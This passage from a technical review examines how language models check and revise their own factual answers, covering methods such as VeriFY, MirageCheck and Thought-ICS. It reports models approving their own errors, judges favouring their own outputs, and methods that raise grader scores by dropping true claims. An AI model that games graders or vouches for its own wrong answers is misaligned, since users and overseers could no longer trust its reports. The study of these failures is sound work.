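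$$e_1 = e_0 \;-\; \underbrace{r_p\, r_d\, e_0}_{\text{errors repaired}} \;+\; \underbrace{\rho\,\phi\,(1 - e_0)}_{\text{errors introduced}}$$

For molecular formulas, $e_0 = 0.22$, $r_d = 0.82$ and $r_p = 0.97$. If false alarms do no harm, the predicted error rate is 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. The procedure needed about 1.75 times as many model calls as an unchecked answer.

Detecting an error helps little if the model cannot produce a correct answer. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged a formation energy when repeated samples disagreed. Where the system could extract the values, the share of errors caught rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate did not fall. Only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

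Outside data can also cause false alarms. In the same study, a check against one database flagged 116 values for the band gap, an electronic property of materials. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values that were flagged because the database held theoretical values, which are systematically lower.

A model can also answer from memory instead of using the documents it has. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced the expected value in every retrieved passage, so that an answer from memory would contradict the text. It then tested whether an entailment model, which scores how far a passage supports a claim, could distinguish these answers from ones based on the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the entailment model's AUROC on the cited passages was 0.532, about the same as guessing. Its average support score was higher for claims from memory (0.329 against 0.214), although none of the 35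 passages cited for them contained the value claimed.

The paper attributes the problem to how models choose citations, not to the quality of the verifier. That explanation seems to understate the verifier's failure, since the contradiction was in the passage. A citation and a passing support score are therefore weak evidence that the model used the document.

The quality of the evidence also matters. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models judging claims from memory had macro F1 scores of 0.1 to 0.3. Macro F1 is averaged across the possible verdicts, and a perfect score is 1. Reasoning added only 0.06, and the researchers found that models needed curated evidence to perform well.

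### VeriFY: training a model to check its answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check short factual answers as part of writing them. Their method, VeriFY, uses worked examples called traces, which they build as follows:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a verification question about the answer.
3. The first model answers this question without seeing its earlier answer.
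4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the trace ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

In one trace, the question is who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model first answers Eisenhower, then Truman, which is correct. CoVe is designed to use such a correction in the revised answer. VeriFY instead trains the model to say that it doesn't know, which can prevent a wrong answer but doesn't teach the model to replace it with the right one.

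Training normally raises the probability of every token in an example, so this trace would also teach the model that the answer is Eisenhower. VeriFY avoids this by *masking the loss*. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and masking leaves the wrong stages out of it:

$$L = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\ \sum_{t \in s_j} \log p(t \mid \text{everything before } t)$$

Here $s_j$ is stage $j$ of the trace, $t$ is a token in it, and $H_j$ is 1 if the stage contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The false answer stays in the context, so the model still learns how to react to it. A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to and including the last false stage.

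The researchers compared VeriFY with two other methods. Knowledge probing trains a model to decline questions it used to get wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and abstains if they disagree. In the table, "given up" means the original model answered correctly but the new one abstains. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct. Recall, defined differently here from its earlier uses, is the number of correct answers divided by the total of correct and given-up answers. All figures are percentages on TriviaQA, and the VeriFY rows use span masking.

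| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Given up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 77.0 | 22.0 | – | 77.8 | – |
| | Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 90.3 | 82.8 |
| | Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| | VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 88.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 79.9 | 14.8 | – | 84.4 | – |
| | Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
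| | Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 96.6 | 73.1 |
| | VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 88.7 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 55.5 | 40.5 | – | 57.8 | – |
| | Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| | Self-consistency | 14.8 | 1.7 | 40.6 | 89.6 | 26.8 |
| | VeriFY | 52.2 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 73.2 | 90.0 |

Across the eight models in the study, VeriFY with span masking lost between 4.5 and 9.2 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 8.8 to 22.3 for knowledge probing and 4.0 to 40.6 for self-consistency. VeriFY's main advantage is that it rarely loses many correct answers, but on Gemma-2-9B it was barely better than self-consistency.

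On Qwen2.5-3B, VeriFY gave 18.7 more correct answers per 100 questions than knowledge probing, but also 13.4 more wrong ones. Knowledge probing is the better choice for this model if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

Span masking preserved more correct answers than unmasked training on all eight models. But on five of them, unmasked training left the fewest wrong answers, because it made the models abstain more. The results therefore do not show that unmasked traces teach models to repeat false answers, which was the rationale for masking.

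Altinisik and colleagues also trained models with one type of verification question at a time. Rephrasing the original question gave the best balance of precision and recall on both models tested, though by a small margin. In their example, the model wrongly calls Toronto the capital of Canada, and rephrasing is the only one of the nine question types that doesn't mention Toronto. This fits the earlier finding that open questions work better than ones containing the claim.

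VeriFY's training data, however, includes only traces in which a correct first answer passed the check or a wrong one failed it, so the model is never trained on a check that confirms a wrong answer. Retrieval is meant to address that failure. The trained model also writes the whole trace as one text, with its first answer still in context, much as in joint CoVe. The study has no CoVe baseline, so it does not show whether the training makes up for this.

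The traces also have to suit the model being trained. After training on traces from Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B had not learned when to abstain, and its precision was still 57.8%.

### Other ways to train for factual accuracy

Withholding a long answer makes little sense when it contains only a few errors. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. To make the training examples, they scored the reasoning steps with VeriScore and had GPT-5 remove content that came from low-scoring steps.

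On five sets of long-form questions, the average $F_1@K$ for Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6 to 70.6. Training the model to abstain lowered the average to 30.2. VeriScore both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the 5-point gain may come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts.

Training a model to answer does not necessarily make it better at checking answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on solving reduced its accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training on judging raised it to 65.7%. The 7B model trained to judge also solved problems about as well as the one trained to solve them (38.4% against 38.9%), using about a quarter of the tokens. Mathematics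 has answers that a program can check, so it is uncertain how much these results apply to factual claims.

### Effects on creativity

A method that makes a model more cautious might also make it less inventive. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues tested this in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025), using CoVe, retrieval and DoLa. DoLa is a decoding method that subtracts an earlier layer's token scores from the last layer's, which favours tokens whose scores rise in the later layers.

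They used two benchmarks, NeoCoder and CS4. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems with a growing list of forbidden techniques. Its novelty score is the share of techniques in a solution that do not appear in any of about 30 human solutions. CS4 asks for stories that satisfy up to 39 constraints, and its diversity score multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences. The table shows approximate changes relative to the same model without the method.

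| Method | NeoCoder novelty | CS4 diversity |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Llama 1B up to +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B +2 to +4%; Mistral 7B −3 to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B +5 to +8%; Mistral 7B +2% |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5 to −0.5%; Mistral 7B once reached +3% | Llama 1B −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral 7B −3 to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5 to +3%, depending on the model | Not tested |

The share of programs that worked and obeyed the constraints hardly changed, and neither did the corresponding quality score for stories. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that verification questions make the model consider other solutions. They did not test this explanation, and a second draft of any kind might have the same effect.

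The measures are also narrow. The novelty score counts unusual techniques, as identified by GPT-5-mini, even in programs that fail. The diversity score tends to fall as a text gets longer because word sequences repeat, so a revision could raise the score by shortening a story. Neither benchmark measures factual errors, so the study cannot show how much accuracy changes when creativity rises or falls.

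### Small test sets and automatic graders

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends about eight points either way. Comparing two methods on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but a difference of two points could still easily be due to chance.

Larger test sets do not remove errors by the grader. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one Llama model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. The five did not include VeriFY or the method of Luo and colleagues. None substantially outperformed the model without retraining. The experiment was smaller than the original studies, and one method received only a tenth of its published training, so the result does not show that the methods cannot work.

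Their tests of the grading are more broadly useful. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking changed. Switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

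Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where their labels agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A method can therefore raise its score by removing true claims that are hard to confirm through search. One of the five methods had the highest precision on biographies but averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

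Grader error of this size could explain most of the few-point differences between methods. It is much less likely to explain the fall from 22% to 4% in wrong molecular formulas, where the grader could check the answer against an exact value.

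## Tests on fixed answers: which errors a model approves

When a model checks its answer and the answer stays wrong, the model may have approved the error, or noticed it and failed to fix it. To measure the model's judgement separately, researchers store its answer, show it the question and the stored answer in a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is correct. The model doesn't revise anything, so its only possible mistakes are accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. Unlike in factored verification, the model can see the answer while checking it.

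### Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma answered each question in a few words, using greedy decoding, and picked one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A second prompt showed it the question and its answer, labelled "Your answer", and asked for a Y or an N. A third prompt added that verdict and asked what Gemma now believed the correct answer was.

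Gemma's first answers were correct 75.5% of the time. It approved 98% of the correct answers but also 68% of the wrong ones, so its approval raised the chance that an answer was correct only from 75.5% to about 81%. A rejection was more informative, since about five in six rejected answers were wrong.

Two measures from signal detection theory separate a verifier's ability from its leniency. Let $H$ be the share of correct answers that it approves, $F$ the share of wrong answers that it approves, and $z$ the function that turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

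$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

A verifier that approves right and wrong answers equally often has a $d'$ of 0, and a negative $c$ means that it leans towards yes. Gemma had a $d'$ of 1.67 and a $c$ of −1.34. (Kumaran and colleagues use "false alarm" in the signal-detection sense, for a wrong answer that the model approves, which is the opposite of the usage here.)

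If the assumptions behind these measures hold, a stricter threshold that favors neither approving nor rejecting answers would cut Gemma's false acceptances to about 20% but raise its false alarms from 2% to about 20%. On these questions, Gemma would catch roughly 870 more errors but also flag about 1,000 more correct answers.

The third prompt shows what followed from the verdicts. Gemma had given 1,764 wrong answers:

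| | Rejected by Gemma | Approved by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 540 | 1,224 |
| Changed in the third prompt | 528 | about 328 |

Gemma changed nearly every error it had rejected and about a quarter of the errors it had approved. Around a third of the new answers were correct, whether Gemma had rejected or approved the original. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The paper's significance test result implies that roughly 310 wrong answers became right and 40 right ones became wrong.

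That leaves about 900 errors that Gemma approved and kept, and about 550 that it replaced with another wrong answer. Better detection would help only with the first group.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, was less lenient. It approved 95% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct only 27% of the time.

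### How a model can notice its own error

With greedy decoding, every token in the answer was the model's most probable one. If the check used only those same probabilities, it would approve everything. Gemma rejected 540 errors, so the check must use some other information.

Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory. Somebody who can't recall an actor's name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Writing an answer is like recall, because the model has only the question. During the check it has both the question and a finished answer, and can assess how well they fit together.

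The verdicts on wrong answers support this account. When Gemma wrote a wrong answer, the probability it had assigned to the answer's tokens was no better than chance at predicting whether it would later approve the answer (an AUROC of about 0.5). Its stated confidence was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at every token. They used the activations at the line break directly after the answer. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so these reflect the question and the answer but not the request to verify. The table compares the probes with the best combination of outward signals, such as stated confidence and token probabilities.

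| What the probe predicts | For which answers | Outward signals, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict | All | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict | Wrong ones | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the new answer is correct | Wrong ones that Gemma changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Gemma's verdict was evidently mostly determined before it was requested. But the first two rows show how well the probe predicts that *verdict*, including the mistaken approvals, so an AUROC of 0.986 doesn't mean that the probe can tell true answers from false ones.

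Stated confidence was almost useless for predicting which errors the model can correct (0.524, last row). The probe did better, but its score of 0.614 is still weak, and anyone who used it to decide which answers to retry would often choose badly. The probe reached 0.862 on part of MNLI, a dataset in which the model labels the relation between two sentences. MNLI has only three labels, so a model that rejects one has only two left.

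To test whether the verdict depends on these activations, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages over many answers. Gemma then lost nearly all ability to tell right answers from wrong ones ($d'$ fell from 1.17 to 0.09). Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, brought $d'$ back to 0.89. Disrupting only the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

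In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found further support for the recall account by training models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. In all four model families, models learned to verify a fact before they learned to produce it. A similar gap appeared with real facts. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

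Failed recall also seems common in strong models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly.

When Davidson and colleagues continued training models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but approved both the new and old answers when shown each. A recognition check can therefore pass an outdated claim that the model would no longer write.

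### Planted errors

The false NBA scores were altered versions of the true ones, and not mistakes that GPT-5.4 had made. A model may find its own mistakes much harder to reject. Kumaran and colleagues examined this with 1,929 of the trivia questions, for which GPT-4o wrote three kinds of wrong answer. Gemma's false acceptance rates were:

| Wrong answer | Approved |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
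| Planted, plausible | 31% |
| Planted, on the topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Planted, unrelated | 2% |

Gemma approves its own wrong answers more often than planted ones. This could be because it favours its own answers, or because its own errors are harder to judge. Its own errors all come from questions it failed, while the planted errors cover the whole set, and Gemma knew most of those answers. Anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can easily reject Lyon. The paper gives both explanations, the first in a figure caption and the second in the appendix.

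The prompt also labeled the planted answers "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer", and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels alone can bias a verdict. A fair test needs wrong answers that real models gave and the same prompt for every answer.

### Six models judging each other's errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with questions about medical images. They used five datasets and six open models that accept images, three of them specialised in medicine. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh prompt, judged its own answers with the image in view.

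On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Of all verdicts, 48.5% were wrong. The false acceptance rate exceeded the false alarm rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

A smaller test shows that some of these approvals were weak evidence that an answer was correct. The researchers took 255 answers Phi-4 had approved, each paired with a conflicting answer to the same question, and asked Phi-4 about both. It approved both in 187 cases. When the two answers were a plain yes and a plain no, it approved both in 63 of 68 cases.

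A model this lenient will approve many of its own errors simply because it approves almost anything. To separate leniency from a bias towards its own errors, Jin and colleagues had every model judge every wrong answer from all six, 20,394 answers in all, without saying which model had written them. They then fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{1-P(\text{approve})} = a_v + b_g + k_d + s_v \cdot \text{own} + \text{question effects}$$

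Here $a_v$ is the general leniency of verifier $v$, $b_g$ accounts for some models' errors being more convincing to all verifiers, and $k_d$ accounts for differences between datasets. The variable "own" is 1 when the verifier wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. After these adjustments, $s_v$ measures verifier $v$'s extra tendency to approve its own errors, and $e^{s_v}$ expresses it as an odds ratio.

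The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 (Lingshu) to 8.53 (MedGemma), all clearly above 1. If a verifier would approve a given error half the time when another model made it, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would approve the same error 70% of the time when it made the error itself. An odds ratio of 8.53 raises that to about 90%.

Models may tend to approve their own answers whether right or wrong. In a further experiment with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the verifiers favoured their own answers in both halves, but the preference was 7.1 points stronger for the wrong ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). This difference varied widely between models, at 26 points for Gemma 4 and about −1 for MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio in the main test. The evidence that models are especially prone to approve their own errors is therefore much weaker than the evidence that each model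 tends to approve its own answers.

The main test has a milder form of the problem with Gemma's planted answers. A verifier's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, but some of the other models' errors come from questions the verifier got right. The question effects in the formula account for part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using tasks where a judge chooses the better of two answers. When the judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it was not favouring its own answers. On average, mistakes that the judge made regardless of which model wrote the answer accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

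The remaining excess was larger in larger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the smallest Qwen2.5 models had no measurable excess, but it was 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Choosing between two answers is also a different task from approving one, so these results don't refute the odds ratios. They do suggest that much of the apparent favouritism comes from models judging badly on questions they cannot answer. Favouritism and poor judgement both make a model likely to approve wrong answers, so the cause hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to trust a self-check.

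### Hiding the answer is not always enough

CoVe hides the draft to stop the model from copying it. If copying caused most false acceptances, a model that answered again without seeing its first answer should often get the question right. Jin and colleagues tried this on 1,503 wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. Under stricter rescoring, 75.7% of the new answers repeated the error, 8.3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in some other way or unclear.

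They also used the second answer as a verifier, approving the first answer when the two agreed. Averaged over the datasets, this method approved about 90% of wrong answers, while asking directly approved 73% in the same comparison.

Hiding the draft did help in CoVe's own experiments, probably because the verification questions were easier than the original one. In the medical test, the model was given the original question and image again. With the same prompt and little randomness in sampling, it will tend to repeat its answer, whether right or wrong.

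Some of this may be specific to images. If a model misreads a scan, every new prompt may start from the same misreading, whereas with text there are often several ways to arrive at a fact. Medical images also seem unusually hard to check. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on them than on everyday images. All six models in the study were also small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

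However, text questions can produce the same result. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) collected 81 trivia errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. When given only the question in a new chat, the model corrected none of them. Tran selected these errors because they persisted, so the result doesn't show how common they are. When allowed to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct.

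Telling the model the correct answer repaired 75–95% of the errors, but the model also adopted plausible wrong answers when the user supplied them, so the repairs don't necessarily show that it recognized the correct answer. A retrieved sentence that contained the answer also repaired 67–76% of persistent errors, while one that lacked it repaired at most 12%, or 16% under another way of scoring. Across the models that Tran tested, a sentence without the answer also made up to 70% of previously correct answers wrong.

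Large models repeat errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that on GPQA's science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in 28% of cases, no matter who ran them. Part of that confidence came from the answer's position among the options, and a few questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

### Using a different model as verifier

A second model should be less likely to share the first one's errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong second model detected 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for the first model in a fresh session. On code, the second model found slightly more errors (40% against 37%), but a smaller share of its flags were correct (36% against 47%).

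Different models' errors are not fully independent. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on past stock index prices, where each was right more than 90% of the time. Their errors coincided more than twice as often as they would by chance. If each model were wrong on 8% of questions, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of them, and twice that rate would be about 1.3%. A second model is therefore less useful than it would be if errors were independent, but it is still useful.

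A verifier may miss more of another model's errors than its own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared 15 models as both solvers and verifiers and found that errors from stronger models were harder to catch. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. A verifier that catches most of an old model's errors may therefore miss more of those made by a newer, stronger model.

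### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues wanted a check that needs no second model, and began by testing what kind of evidence a verifier can use. They asked five models to judge statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Without extra information, the models judged correctly in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when they received the coordinate that settled the question, and fell to 44% when they received the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. The evidence therefore has to distinguish the proposed answer from its alternatives, and even then the models often failed to use it.

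Their method, MirageCheck, looks for that kind of evidence. It rechecks only answers that the model has already approved. In an invented example, a question asks which organ is enlarged on an abdominal scan, and the model has approved the answer "spleen".

1. *Contrast.* In a fresh prompt, the model answers the question without seeing "spleen" and says "liver". Another prompt, which has both answers but no image, turns the disagreement into a neutral question: on which side of the image is the enlarged organ?
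2. *Measure.* A new prompt contains the image and this question, but neither answer. The model reports that the organ is on the left, and the procedure stores this observation.
3. *Bind.* The model receives the observation and the two answers in random order, without being told which came first. The liver normally appears on the left of such a scan, so it chooses "liver", and MirageCheck withdraws the approval of "spleen".

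The second answer is used only to work out what to look for, not as a vote. This resembles factored CoVe, except that the verification question must distinguish between two specific answers.

The gain was substantial, but its exact size is unclear because Jin and colleagues report results by model and by dataset, and the two averages should match but do not. The shares of correct answers rejected in the table were calculated from other figures in the paper.

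| Averages taken from | Check | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by model | Direct question | 71.0% | 18.6% |
| | MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% |
| Results by dataset | Direct question | 72.9% | 16.1% |
| | MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38.0% |

The strongest competing method has the model list what it sees before being shown the proposed answer. MirageCheck reduced false acceptances compared with that method by 14.6 points according to the first set of results and by 19.4 points according to the second.

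MirageCheck can only withdraw approvals, so it cannot reduce false alarms, and it roughly doubled them in both sets of results. At about the models' average accuracy in one of the experiments, 41 of 100 answers would be correct. Based on the first set of results, the direct question would approve 42 wrong answers and 33 correct ones. MirageCheck would approve 26 of each, so half the answers it approved would still be wrong.

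MirageCheck withdraws approvals selectively. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, it cut false acceptances from 72% to 40%, while false alarms rose from 15% to 31%. Withdrawing approvals at random until false acceptances fell to 40% would have raised false alarms to about 53%. The paper's random control is less informative because it seems to withdraw only about 9% of approvals, far fewer than MirageCheck. On MedXpert-QA, the hardest dataset for every method, MirageCheck was barely better than guessing when right and wrong answers count equally.

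Hiding the answers during the Measure stage helped only a little. False acceptances rose by 3.0 points when the model saw both answers at that stage, but by 19 points when the researchers left out the Contrast stage, so most of the benefit came from asking a better question.

MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer on the two datasets where the researchers counted them. They compared it with a majority vote over nine direct checks, on 1,103 answers for which all the methods in the comparison returned a verdict. The vote approved 76% of the wrong answers and rejected 11% of the correct ones, while MirageCheck approved 56% of the wrong answers and rejected 25% of the correct ones.

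## Revision experiments: what checking repairs and what it breaks

When a model revises an answer based on its own checks, a false alarm can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. To measure this, researchers grade the first answer, let the model check and revise it, and grade the result. The change in accuracy combines the number of wrong answers the revision fixed with the number of right answers it broke, and the two are worth knowing separately.

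### The break-even point

Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate $b$ is the share of right answers that become wrong. Accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

so the change is $a' - a = (1-a)f - ab$, which is positive only if

$$a < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, it raises accuracy only for models that start below 80%. A model that starts at 60% gains 8 points and loses 3. A model that starts at 90% gains 2 points and loses 4.5, so it would be more accurate without revision.

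Two results from earlier sections show how much the effect of revision depends on the break rate. Gemma fixed only about 18% of its wrong trivia answers, but it broke less than 1% of the right ones. Its break-even point was therefore about 96%, well above its starting accuracy of 75.5%. When Polat and colleagues asked models to criticise and revise their own formation energies, the models fixed roughly 40% of the wrong answers and broke nearly 30% of the right ones. Their break-even point was about 58%, below their starting accuracy of 69%, so their accuracy fell.

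If the two rates stay the same in every round, repeated revision moves accuracy towards the break-even point $a^* = f/(f+b)$. After $n$ rounds it is

$$a_n = a^* + (1-f-b)^n\,(a_0 - a^*)$$

If both rates stay constant, a model that starts below the break-even point cannot rise above it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) makes this assumption and derives an upper limit on accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates and notes that Liu and Meng arrived at them independently.

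### Gains that came from the answer key

Some early papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several of those experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. A program compared each answer with the correct one, and the model revised only if they differed. The model therefore never had a chance to break a right answer, so $b = 0$ and accuracy could not fall.

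Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the answer key. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), everyday knowledge questions (CommonSenseQA) and multi-step factual questions answered from memory (HotpotQA).

| Model | Task | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised twice, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
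| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Random guessing would produce most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA when the answer key is used to reject wrong answers. Each question has five options, so picking a new one at random after each rejection would fix half the errors within two attempts, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with the key.

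Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per task (100 for HotpotQA), so its drop from 82% to 80% is a difference of four questions. GPT-3.5's steep drop on CommonSenseQA was measured on 1,221 questions and can't be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and that asking the model to look for problems pushes it to switch to one of them.

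The break rate also depends on the wording of the review prompt. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58% after one round of review, depending on which of three prompts it received.

A weak first prompt can also make self-correction appear more helpful than it is. An earlier paper reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task that requires a text to include a given set of concepts, but its review prompt explained the task better than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

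*The Calibration Floor* (2026) identifies another source of error in these comparisons. If the grading program can't find the final answer in the first response but can find it in the revision, it records a fix even though the content may be the same. The paper separates such changes in readability from changes between two readable answers. In its experiments on small and medium-sized models, changes in readability accounted for nearly all of the swing between apparent gains and losses. They may also explain the suspicious GPQA gains of CoVe and Self-Refine.

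### Rolling back to the first wrong step

The models that Huang and colleagues tested are long obsolete. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, ran a larger experiment with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Their six benchmarks cover mathematics, science and common sense. Their method, Thought-ICS, works like this:

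1. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time until it reaches an answer.
2. It judges whether the answer is right. If so, the procedure ends.
3. If not, the model names the first step that is wrong.
4. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. Then the procedure returns to the second step.

This is a form of rollback, and it preserves whatever came before the error. In one example, Qwen 32B was asked to find the distance between two parallel lines. It used a wrong approach in step 3 but identified step 4 as the error, so the first rollback kept step 3 and the next attempt also gave a wrong answer. The second rollback removed step 3, and the model then found the correct distance, 7. Across the experiments, new attempts succeeded 2.7 times as often when the text kept after rollback contained no error.

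When an answer key identified the wrong answers, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points, depending on the model. When the models had to judge for themselves, the average gain was 3.3 points. They corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and changed 3.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones.

At these rates, revision stops improving accuracy once first answers are right 10.8/(10.8 + 3.9), or about 73%, of the time. The models' first answers were right about 51% of the time, so the formula gives an expected gain of 0.49 × 10.8 − 0.51 × 3.9 = 3.3 points, which matches the observed gain. If the same rates applied to a model that was already 90% accurate, revision would lower its accuracy by 2.4 points.

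That last step assumes that the rates don't change with accuracy, and the same study's results are good reason to doubt it. Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B (an open OpenAI model) all started at about 62%, where the pooled rates predict a gain of 1.7 points. Llama and Qwen each gained less than one point, and GPT-OSS gained 11.1. So 73% describes this particular mix of models and tasks, and finding out whether checking helps a given model requires measuring that model's two rates.

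### Correct answers that stay in the loop

As the rounds went on, the models flagged a larger share of both wrong and right answers. At the first check, they flagged 55% of wrong answers and passed 89% of right ones. Over all rounds, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers but passed only 74.9% of right ones. Samanta and colleagues describe this as a growing failure to recognise correct answers.

This pattern must be partly a selection effect. Answers that the model accepts leave the loop, so the correct answers that remain include many it has already flagged. The model could therefore produce these figures without getting any worse at judging answers. Either way, for the user, every extra round gives the model another chance to replace a correct answer.

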